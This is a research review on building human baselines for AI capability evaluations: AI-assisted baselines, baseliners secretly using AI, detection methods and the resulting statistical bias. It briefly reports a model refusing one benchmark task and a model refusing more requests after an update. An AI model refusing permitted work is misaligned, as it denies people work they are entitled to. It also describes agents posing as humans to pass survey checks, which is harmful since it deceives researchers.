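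Few evaluators have applied this to groups of people. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the clearest recommendation. It notes that biological and cyber uplift studies typically compare a model's output with what people can find by searching the internet. It suggests measuring a new model's marginal risk against other available models instead, but not relying on that comparison alone, because risk could then grow with every release.

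Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then compared it with other models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The trained version did worse than OpenAI's o3 and looked at most marginally better at biology than existing open models, which contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The tests only compared models with each other, so they didn't measure how much better a person does with gpt-oss than with the tools they already have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open releases with existing tools and models, and notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

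Risk models also differ on whether the baseline attacker has help from AI. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), the baseline is a world in which the developer doesn't deploy its assistant. The developer estimates how long an attack would take a novice in that world and how many novices would be willing to spend that long, then repeats the estimate with the assistant available. Rival assistants would still exist in the baseline world, so the first estimate should logically include their help. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the baseline attacker makes little or no use of AI. That is sensible for estimating how much danger AI adds in total, but it can't isolate the effect of one release.

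Assessors also have to decide which existing tools to include in the baseline. A provider can quickly withdraw a closed model, whereas copies of an open model stay in circulation. A developer that justifies an open release by pointing to an equally capable closed model is treating access that the closed model's provider can end as though it were permanent. Kapoor and colleagues caution, however, that safeguards on closed models can fail, so assessors shouldn't assume that attackers can't use those models.

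Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method isn't a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk, and it covers only risks that someone has already thought of.

The argument applies most directly to control groups, where participants can use existing AI instead of the internet alone. It gives less direct support for using AI-assisted people's scores as the target for a model to beat. The main reason to do that is realism, since a claim that a model outperforms professionals should refer to professionals as they now work.

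### AI help with code but not with judgement

*TasteVal*, which Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn published in October 2026, combines assisted and unaided work in one baseline. They wanted to measure experimental research taste, meaning how well someone chooses experiments and interprets the results once the research problem is fixed. Each of the eight tasks is an open-ended machine learning problem with two roles. A Researcher decides what to try and describes each experiment in words. A Coder writes the program, runs it on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports what happened.

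The Coder is always Opus 4.8, and the Researcher is either the model under test or one of 24 human experts. Each Researcher has 40 hours of chip time and a 120-hour time limit. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before they started.

The ban on using AI to design experiments or interpret results works only if the Coder doesn't do the expert's thinking. An expert who could write "improve the score" would get Opus 4.8's judgement as well as its programming. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use a second AI system to check every description and reject any that would leave research decisions to the Coder. A third checks the Coder's reports and sends back any that interpret the results or suggest a next step. The experts get AI help with programming, as most researchers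 now do, but choose their experiments themselves.

Because everyone uses the same Coder, differences in scores should mostly reflect judgement. If the experts had written their own code, a good scientist who programmed slowly might have finished fewer experiments and seemed to have poor judgement. This approach could work wherever one person can give another complete written instructions. It would be hard to use for fixing an obscure software bug, where deciding what to try and editing the code are nearly the same activity.

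Jaffe and Sherburn score each Researcher by a *compute multiplier*:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the experts needed to reach a given score}}{\text{chip hours the model needed to reach it}}$$

The "given score" is the final score of whichever side did worse. If the best expert used all 40 hours and the model passed the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The whole interval is above 1, so the model probably used chip time better than the experts, but its advantage could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. Its advantage in final results was much smaller than its advantage in speed. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the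 best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. The comparison somewhat favored the experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn took the best of at least two expert attempts on each task but averaged six attempts by the model.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in release date: GPT-4, the experts, or Opus 5.0. People have no release date, so Jaffe and Sherburn gave the experts that of Opus 4.8. They convert each result into expert units using models that can be measured against two neighbouring references. The figure of 2.30 therefore comes from comparing Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0 and converting the result. The experts' date is also a useful label, because they used Opus 4.8 as their programmer, and experts with a better one might have scored higher.

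Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8 as the Researcher. Its multiplier was 0.84 (95% interval 0.45 to 1.78), so its taste was about as good as the experts'. An expert allowed to ask Opus 4.8 what to try next would have had a second opinion roughly equal to their own. That might have raised the expert baseline and reduced Opus 5.5's lead, but nobody has measured the effect. The Opus 5.5 result shows only that the model has better experimental taste than experts working without AI advice, not that it outperforms a research team using AI for everything.

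### AI help with the whole task

METR did not divide the work this way for RE-Bench, where it allowed AI tools throughout. Kwa and colleagues averaged the RE-Bench scores of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, and they warn that these scores "may be biased upwards" because people could use AI.

AI help biases a baseline only if the baseline is meant to represent people without AI. For someone asking whether a model can match a working machine-learning engineer, AI help is part of the engineer's normal performance and needs no correction. But METR put the RE-Bench results on the same scale as those from HCAST, where people from the same pool could not use AI. Knowing that RE-Bench allowed AI isn't enough to subtract its effect from the scores, because permission doesn't show how much each person relied on AI.

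| Test | AI help with writing code | AI help with deciding what to do |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| RE-Bench | Allowed | Allowed |
| *TasteVal* | Opus 4.8 wrote all the code | Forbidden |
| *AppSci-Bench* | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 allowed | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 allowed |

*AppSci-Bench* named the AI tool people could use and allowed it for everything, so its comparisons estimate what a person adds to a model. That would be useful to a company deciding whether to keep people involved. People with Opus 4.8 averaged 0.99 on an invoice-checking task, while an automated agent running on the same model averaged 0.72. On a slide-making task, the agent led 0.70 to 0.54. The people were also better at finding out what the simulated client wanted, uncovering 83% of the requirements compared with the model's 59%. The estimates are rough because only two people did each task,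 and they may overstate the agent's performance because its average covers only successful attempts.

### Which model, how much practice, how much money

One objection is that an AI-assisted baseline describes only one combination of model, user and budget. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that a different Coder, compute budget or level of expert skill could change their multipliers. Opus 5.0's multiplier also depended on its reasoning effort. It was 0.58 at low effort, well behind the experts, and 1.29 at the maximum, ahead of them. The setting would presumably also affect the score of a baseliner who used the model as an assistant.

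An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, including pay, while an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert attempt, a developer could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result. Whether a model has matched an expert may therefore depend on whether the evaluator gives both the same chip time or the same budget.

Practice at instructing an AI is harder to control. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiment descriptions per expert attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the expert had left something out. Rejections per proposed experiment fell by 69% between the first ten hours of chip time and the last ten. The experts seem to have been learning to instruct an AI programmer while the researchers were measuring their taste. This may not have affected their scores much, since rejected descriptions used no chip time.

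Beginners may get even less out of their tools. METR (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model explain what went wrong. Novices with a model can score below the model working alone. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that a person new to AI might fail at a task but succeed after six months of learning to use AI.

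Supporters can reply that every human baseline depends on who the people were and what they had to work with. Evaluators can state the model, its settings and the budget. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested testing participants' skill with AI, training them beforehand, or giving each group a similar mix of beginners and experienced users. Another interviewee had seen a model begin refusing more requests after an update, so developers would also need to keep the version fixed for the length of a study. These measures work well for the model and the budget but less well for practice, because a short training session can't reproduce months of daily use.

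### A baseline that includes the thing it measures

Critics also object that AI help makes the baseline depend partly on the abilities evaluators want to measure. As with METR's completion times, a baseline from people who always have the latest model would rise as models improved and hide their progress.

One reply is to keep the assistant fixed, as Jaffe and Sherburn did. They compared Opus 5.5 with experts who had Opus 4.8 as an assistant, and later models can be compared with the same baseline. The overlap between the assistant and the model being tested is greatest when Opus 4.8 is itself the Researcher, and it might be unusually good at instructing another copy of itself. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a difference well within the noise.

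That test covers only the model's side. All the experts worked through the Coder, and some may have missed being able to read and edit the code themselves. All 24 asked another AI system about the Coder's progress, with a median of 28 questions each. Models asked far fewer questions, which may mean the experts found the arrangement more awkward.

Keeping the assistant fixed also weakens the original case for an AI-assisted baseline. By 2028, experts with Opus 4.8 may be as unrepresentative as experts without AI are now. That baseline would still be useful for tracking progress, but no longer for estimating what a new model adds to the tools then in use.

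### Measuring people again for each generation of tools

Keeping an AI-assisted baseline current means recruiting people repeatedly. The laboratory trial that METR describes cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. An evaluator can rerun an automated test on a new model in days, but a trial needs new participants, because people who have already done the tasks will have learned from them.

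Repeating the human part of *TasteVal* with a newer Coder would be cheaper. At the average cost per attempt, 24 new expert attempts would cost about $219,000. A large developer could afford this, though finding suitable experts may be harder than paying them. Jaffe and Sherburn can add new models without new experts by comparing them with Opus 5.0, but the human baseline would still come from experts who used the older Coder.

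METR's answer is to run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly simple. A trial could therefore include one group with the newest model, one with last year's model and one with no AI. Comparing the first group with the second would show what the new model adds to existing tools, and comparing it with the third would show how much AI adds in total.

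Under this schedule, developers will sometimes release a model before anyone has measured people using it. METR thinks that may be tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if the next trial goes badly. A developer can't recall the weights of an open model, so the trial would have to come before the release.

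## Whether baseliners use AI against the rules, and what prevents it

Every baseline described so far has a rule about AI use, and the evaluator's interpretation of the results holds only if participants follow that rule. Even an AI-assisted baseline can include a partial ban, as in *TasteVal*. Most of the evidence on whether people obey such rules comes from crowd workers, who do short, unsupervised online jobs for a dollar or two. Researchers have published far less about the professionals whom safety evaluators hire.

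### Unwatched crowd work

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words. The researchers ran the task in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, and their instructions didn't mention AI. They estimated that 33–46% of the 46 different summaries they collected from 44 workers came from a language model.

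The estimate relied on a small language model trained to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. The human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for a study published in 2019. The AI examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote when given the same instructions as the workers. The classifier labelled 99% of its test examples correctly. It gives each text a probability of being AI-written, so the estimate depends on the cut-off. Of the 46 summaries, 21 scored above 50% and 15 scored above 98%.

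Keystroke logs provided a separate check, because the classifier used only the finished text. Workers typed five of the 46 summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human-written. The other 41 involved some pasting, which was weak evidence of AI use by itself because many workers had pasted in sentences from the abstract to rearrange them. But 13 of the 41 shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, so the pasted words probably came from somewhere else. The classifier labelled ten of those 13 AI-written.

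A month later the team moved to Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) first gave the same task to 168 workers, again without mentioning AI, and estimated that about a third used it. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Some workers saw a direct request not to use AI, and others a hint that the researchers wanted human answers. Some saw the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy its text, and for others copying and pasting was disabled. The table shows the estimated share of workers who used AI in each version.

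| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either obstacle cut AI use by almost half, and no single measure cut it nearly as much. The direct request alone lowered estimated use by less than four percentage points, while the share of workers who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The request seems to have reduced admissions more than actual use. Veselovsky and colleagues were also nearly certain that 31 workers had used AI, because these workers had finished implausibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it. A baseliner's signed statement that they used no AI is therefore weak evidence.

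### Newer measurements, and software that takes surveys

More recent figures vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with about 50 people each on Prolific and MTurk. They suspected AI use if someone had copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, had pasted something for every open question, or had admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Some of the MTurk figure may reflect older kinds of fraud, because 40.8% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests they weren't acting independently.

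The drop on Prolific, from about a third in 2023 to 8%, doesn't show that people there have become more honest, because the tasks were different. Summarising a medical abstract is tedious and easy to hand over to a chatbot, whereas giving an opinion about drones takes seconds. Xu and Malkin's method would also miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes apparent AI involvement in up to 45% of one laboratory's submissions, including the answer "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Xu and Malkin treat the 45% as an upper bound, because copying and pasting can't confirm that someone used AI.

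They also tested two ways of preventing AI use. On Prolific, a page asking people to agree not to use AI cut the flagged share from 8% to zero, but this was a difference of only four people and could easily be chance. On MTurk, they disabled pasting, and at least 27.5% of participants apparently used AI anyway. No keystroke data arrived from 13.7%, who had probably tampered with the script that blocked pasting and logged their typing. In addition, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. This side effect matters to evaluators too, because a rule that makes honest people careless also lowers the human score.

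An AI agent can now complete a whole survey in a web browser without a person typing anything. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) describes one, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that passed about 99.8% of standard attention checks, the questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. That result doesn't measure how many people use such agents.

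Two 2026 studies tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys, and they disagree. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. Even the MTurk cases looked more like older scripted bots, which answer badly, than like modern chatbots, which outperformed people on nearly every measure. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform.

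Neither result is easy to check. Prolific funded the work by Gordon and colleagues, employs two of its authors and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 AI-completed surveys in a pilot and wrongly flagged none of the 124 human ones, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't released the detector. Gordon and colleagues also used participants with high approval ratings, who are probably more reliable than average. Chen and colleagues' higher figures may include inattentive people who failed the tests without using AI.

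Cost is becoming less of a deterrent. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents complete a survey 40 times each in early 2026. Human participants had earned £0.75 for the same survey. Three agents ran on the researchers' own computer for the price of electricity, and the other six cost $0.04 to $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine.

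Some commercial agents follow a ban on AI use even when their users ignore it. When Xu and Malkin tested three agents in February 2026, Gemini refused every version of the survey. Claude completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary version but none of the 30 at the version that asked for answers without AI, while Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30. An evaluator loses nothing by stating the rule on the task page as well as in the contract, though someone running an open model can tell it to pose as a human, as Rilla and colleagues did.

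These platforms matter most for novice baselines, because evaluators may recruit ordinary members of the public there. Evaluators who hire a molecular biologist and check her CV are unlikely to get a bot. But she has access to the same chatbots as everyone else, and she has more to gain from using one when the task takes five hours and is worth $200.

### Contractors who work remotely

Reports about paid specialists come mainly from the training-data industry. Scale AI, a company that supplies human-written examples to AI developers, ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" for Google. According to Futurism, internal documents obtained by *Inc.* describe a large amount of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, some of it generated by GPT models. The programme was meant to employ authorities in their fields but seems to have let in many people who weren't, so it is evidence of weak vetting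 as much as of cheating by real experts. Companies in the industry have since turned to surveillance. Outsource Accelerator describes contractors whose time-tracking software is supposed to stop them using AI to critique AI.

METR watches its baseliners more closely than most. On HCAST it recorded their screens and audio, and staff reviewed recordings for cheating. Kwa and colleagues discarded some attempts for AI use, so some professionals did break the rule, and METR caught some of them. The number isn't known, because Kwa and colleagues count these cases together with other faulty attempts. Screen recordings also can't show a baseliner using AI on a phone, although the audio might pick up someone talking to it.

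METR calculates completion times from successful attempts only, so if AI helps people succeed, undetected AI use would be more common in its final data than in all attempts. Suppose people secretly use AI in 10% of attempts and succeed in 80% of those, while honest attempts succeed 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 80 AI-assisted and 450 honest ones would succeed, so AI-assisted attempts would account for about 15% of the times that METR averages. The distortion would be worst on long tasks, where honest attempts fail most often.

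To check compliance for ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues used the screenshot feature of Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and compared submissions with answers from AI models. A quick question to a chatbot can fall between two screenshots. The comparison should catch someone who submits a model's answer unchanged, but probably not someone who asks a model for a strategy and writes the code alone. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they found any violations.

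The biologists' low scores are some evidence that they mostly complied, since anyone who gave the whole task to one of the models in the study would probably have scored higher. This argument is weaker for the few who scored well, and it depends on which models were available when the biologists did the work.

Remote studies can monitor only their own software. Zhang and colleagues note that the novices in their study could have used AI outside its platform. Some researchers instead restrict what participants can do on the study's web page. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a negotiation study on Prolific, the page blocked copying and intercepted the keyboard shortcuts for screenshots. After three attempts, the session ended and the researchers dropped that person's data. Participants could still photograph the screen with a phone, but that would take some effort.

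### A laboratory with AI blocked

The most tightly controlled study is the trial that METR described, in which 153 novices did laboratory work over eight weeks. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks represented the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in.

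Seventy-seven randomly chosen people had access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Active Site issued laptops and phones to everyone and blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the internet-only group on both the devices and the network. It also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. Participants could read forums but not post on them. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the rules forbade studying the tasks at home.

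Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, so the trial had far fewer successes than were needed to detect a moderate effect.

The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). So the trial makes a very large benefit to novices unlikely, but it doesn't show that AI was useless to them.

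In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI tools to help with the study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them didn't change any conclusion. Only five people in the group completed the main sequence. If all four AI users had been among those five, excluding them would have lowered the group's completion rate from 6.6% to 1.4%, but the gap between the groups still would not have been significant.

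The figure of four relies on participants admitting that they used AI. If the laboratory participants were only as candid as the crowd workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues caught, the true number would be about 11. They may have been more honest, because they spent two months with the staff and used equipment that made cheating difficult. But the blocks applied only to study devices during study hours, and participants went home between sessions. The temptation to cheat also grew over the eight weeks, as people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

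### Answers that carry little trace of AI

Few evaluators have the resources to supervise baseliners for weeks, so they often have to judge from the submitted work whether someone used AI. This works best for prose, because a hundred words involve many small choices and a language model tends to make them in a recognisable way. Rilla and colleagues found that open text separated agents from people far better than timing, mouse behaviour or ratings did. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers had noticed AI-written answers, and they mentioned writing style most often as the sign.

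Code offers fewer stylistic choices. The programming language fixes the grammar, automatic formatters standardise the layout, and two good solutions to a small problem may be nearly identical. Programmers also legitimately paste in examples from documentation, then change them until the program runs. A log full of pasting is normal, and the finished program may contain little of what a chatbot first suggested. Disabling paste would be a bad remedy because it would slow honest people down and distort the completion times METR wants to measure.

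*The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) notes that automated detectors often require a minimum number of words, so they may not work on short answers. They were also unreliable on longer answers. In one comparison, a detector flagged ten responses that human reviewers had considered legitimate, and rated nine of them 100% AI-generated.

Xu and Malkin did find clues in very short replies when they asked questions with no technical answer. When asked for the shape of a red ball, most people wrote "round" or "circle", while 80.4% of suspected AI users described a sphere. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one person among all the others. Evaluators could add a few such questions to a test, but these specific questions will stop working once participants hear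 about them. Someone who used AI only for the hard technical problems would also answer them normally.

AI use is even harder to detect on multiple-choice tests, because an answer looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. Evaluators can only suspect it from a pattern across many questions, such as a person repeatedly choosing the same wrong answers as a particular model. Finding that pattern takes a long test, and the evaluator has to guess which model to compare. Better models also give fewer wrong answers to match.

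Detectors do somewhat better when they combine evidence from all of a person's answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tested detectors on three kinds of AI use. The detectors could identify answers that a model had written from scratch and some that it had revised, but did little better than chance when an agent had completed the survey. In the agent surveys, adding four cues about how a respondent behaved across all their answers raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random AI case than to a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector at 0.75 would get that comparison wrong a quarter of the time, which is too often to justify withholding an expert's pay.

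The most plausible kind of cheating by an expert may leave no trace in the answer. A biologist could ask a chatbot which approach to take, then do everything else herself. An evaluator who wants to rule out this kind of help therefore has to watch people work.

### Correcting an imperfect detector's count

An unreliable detector can still give a fair estimate of how many people in a large group used AI, provided that the evaluator knows its error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of AI users that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of other people that it correctly leaves alone. If *p* is the true share of AI users, the flagged share consists of the users it catches and the honest people it wrongly accuses:

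$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity}\cdot p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. If it flags 20% of baseliners, the true share who used AI is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or 23%. The raw count is slightly too low because the detector misses more AI users than it wrongly flags honest baseliners. If it flags 6%, the true share is 0.01 / 0.65, or 1.5%. Out of 1,000 baseliners, about 15 used AI, and the detector flagged 11 of them along with 49 who didn't. Discarding every flagged attempt would therefore remove mostly honest work.

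Veselovsky and colleagues applied a correction of this kind to their first Prolific study, and their estimate rose from 33.3% to 35.4%. The correction matters more when the raw figure is small. Chen and colleagues found that 2.4% of people tested in person failed the AI tests, which implies a specificity of 0.976. If the tests also catch every agent, the true rate of agents is about 3.7% on the platform where 6% failed and 39.5% on the platform where 41% failed. But people answering alone at home may pay less attention than people in a laboratory. If 6% of honest online participants fail the tests, the platform with the 6% failure rate might have no agents.

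The corrected estimate is therefore only as accurate as the error rates, which have to come from similar people doing similar tasks. A detector tested on medical summaries may have different error rates on Python code. The correction is also of little use for a typical expert baseline, because the group is small. With twelve biologists, one extra flag raises the flagged share by 8 percentage points and the corrected estimate by 13. The correction also doesn't help identify which of them used AI.

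### How payment affects the temptation

METR pays baseliners bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than others, because it wants to know how quickly a motivated professional can work. But the largest rewards then go to people who get help without being noticed, and an honest baseliner who suspects others of doing this has a reason to do the same. Kwa and colleagues found that their payments also encouraged honest contractors to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

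A flat fee creates a weaker version of the same incentive. ABC-Bench's flat $200 comes to $40 an hour for a biologist who takes the full five hours, and $200 an hour for one who uses a chatbot and finishes in one. Someone paid by the hour gains nothing by finishing early and may earn less. Active Site paid participants hourly, with a bonus for completing the study protocol.

Hourly pay works well when sessions have a fixed length and the result is a score, but it works badly for measuring how long tasks take, because it rewards slow work and would make tasks look longer than they are. It also doesn't remove every motive for cheating. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that they were saving time. They may have wanted to save effort, and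 an expert may also want to avoid the embarrassment of failing a task in her own field.

An evaluator who needs completion times could keep the speed bonus but pay it only after someone has watched the whole recording. This would put the most careful checking where the incentive to cheat is strongest, and it would take less time than watching every recording in full.

### How to measure cheating among experts

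Nobody has published a good estimate of how often expert baseliners break a ban on AI. The 2023 crowd-work figures are a poor substitute, because experts earn more, have reputations to protect and are usually monitored in some way. They also face harder tasks, and in 2026 they have access to much better models. It isn't clear whether these differences make cheating more or less common.

Developers such as METR and Liu and colleagues could begin by publishing what they already know about how many attempts they checked, how they checked them, and how many they rejected for AI use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unsanctioned AI use by control participants among the threats to a trial's validity, and recommends monitoring compliance. The number of people checked also matters. If a check finds no cheating among 12 baseliners, the true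 rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence), even if the check never misses a case. To bring that limit below 5%, an evaluator would need to check about 60 people and find no violations.

The checks also need testing. An evaluator could ask some experts to use AI and try to hide it, have others work under supervision without it, and give reviewers both sets of recordings unlabeled. This would measure the sensitivity and specificity that the correction requires, for the relevant tasks and people.

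A randomised comparison could estimate how many baseliners use AI without having to catch any of them. The evaluator would randomly assign experts to work in a supervised room without AI, in the same room with AI, or at home under the ordinary ban. Suppose the supervised groups averaged 0.30 without AI and 0.80 with it, and the home group averaged 0.40. The home group's extra 0.10 would be a fifth of the 0.50 gain from AI, which would suggest that about 20% of them had used it.

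That inference assumes that people who cheat benefit from AI as much as people allowed to use it, and that working at home makes no other difference. Both assumptions are doubtful. People may work better with their own chair and software, so the supervised rooms should match their normal set-up as closely as possible. At ABC-Bench's rate of $200 a task, fees for 60 experts in each group would be a modest $36,000, not counting rooms and supervisors.

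## How much AI help moves a baseline, and which way the safety conclusion errs

Nobody knows how often expert baseliners break a ban on AI, but an evaluator can calculate how much a given amount of cheating would matter. The effect depends on how many baseliners used AI, how much AI changed their results, and how the evaluator uses the human data.

### Average scores

If a share *p* of baseliners secretly use AI, the evaluator records a weighted average of two groups:

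$$\text{observed mean} = (1-p)\times\text{unaided mean} + p\times\text{assisted mean}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts average 0.33 without AI and 0.90 with it, and that a quarter of them use it. The recorded mean is 0.75 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.90, or 0.47. A model that scores 0.45 beats the unaided average, but the evaluator would report that it fell short of unaided experts, and its developer could cite that result in an inability argument.

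| Share of experts who used AI | Recorded expert mean | A model scoring 0.45 appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | Above the experts |
| 10% | 0.39 | Above the experts |
| 25% | 0.47 | Below the experts |
| 45% | 0.59 | Below the experts |

The order changes once 21% of the experts use AI, which takes three people in a group of twelve. The 45% in the last row is the upper-end figure for online participants from *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, and is probably far too high for experts.

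This example only works because AI lifts the experts well above the model under test. Suppose instead that people with AI score exactly what the model scores alone. Writing *m* for the model's score and *u* for the unaided mean, the model's lead over the recorded baseline is:

$$m - \big[(1-p)u + pm\big] = (1-p)(m-u)$$

Cheating then shrinks the model's lead but can't put the model behind. The model can fall behind only if people with AI do better than the model alone. That could happen if a developer tests a small, cheap model against experts who had a leading chatbot on their phones. It could also happen if a person and a model do better together than the model alone, as on the invoice-checking task in *AppSci-Bench*.

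A few changed scores can move a median more than a mean. On ABC-Bench's DNA fragment task, the median biologist scored close to zero, although five of the twelve scored about 0.75 or more. If two of the other seven had used AI and scored 0.90, the median would have risen to about 0.75 or higher, and three of the eight models would no longer have beaten it. But secret AI help would not undermine the published conclusion that the models beat the median biologist, because it would have made the biologists harder to beat.

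McCaslin and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake. If experts have too little time, poor tools or weak incentives, the baseline is too low and the model looks riskier than it is. Both mistakes can occur in one study. If bored experts average 0.20 on their own, and 19% of them use AI to reach 0.90, the recorded mean is again 0.33, so a plausible average is not evidence that people followed the rules.

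### Completion times

Kwa and colleagues combine completion times with a geometric mean, so if a share *p* of baseliners use AI to work *k* times as fast, the recorded time is the time without AI divided by *k* to the power *p*. For example, if a task takes four hours without AI and 30% of baseliners use AI to work twice as fast, the evaluator would record 4 / 2^0.3, or about 3.25 hours.

If the same cheating happened on every task, it would understate each model's time horizon by 19%. That error is modest by the standards of this measurement, equal to about two months of progress at one doubling every seven months. A constant rate of cheating would lower the whole trend line without changing its slope. Cheating concentrated on the longest tasks would do more harm, because it would understate the newest models' horizons most and make recent progress look slower.

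The distortion is larger if AI users also succeed more often, because the averages include only successful attempts. With success rates of 80% for AI users and 50% for everyone else, the recorded time falls to about three hours. But AI may also add long times to the average by letting slow workers finish a task they would otherwise have abandoned.

### Control groups

Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet alone and 30% can with a model. If a fifth of the control group secretly use AI and benefit as much as the people given the model, the control group's success rate rises to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%. The measured ratio of success rates falls from 3.0 to 2.1, and the measured gain from 20 percentage points to 16.

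The measured gain always shrinks by the share of controls who cheat, so if a fifth of them cheat, it shrinks by a fifth. The loss of statistical power is worse. By the standard formula, a trial with 59 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the true difference between 10% and 30%. It has only a 57% chance of detecting the diluted difference, and getting back to 80% would take about 101 people in each group. A developer that treats "no significant difference" as reassurance would be wrong more often and couldn't tell why from the results.

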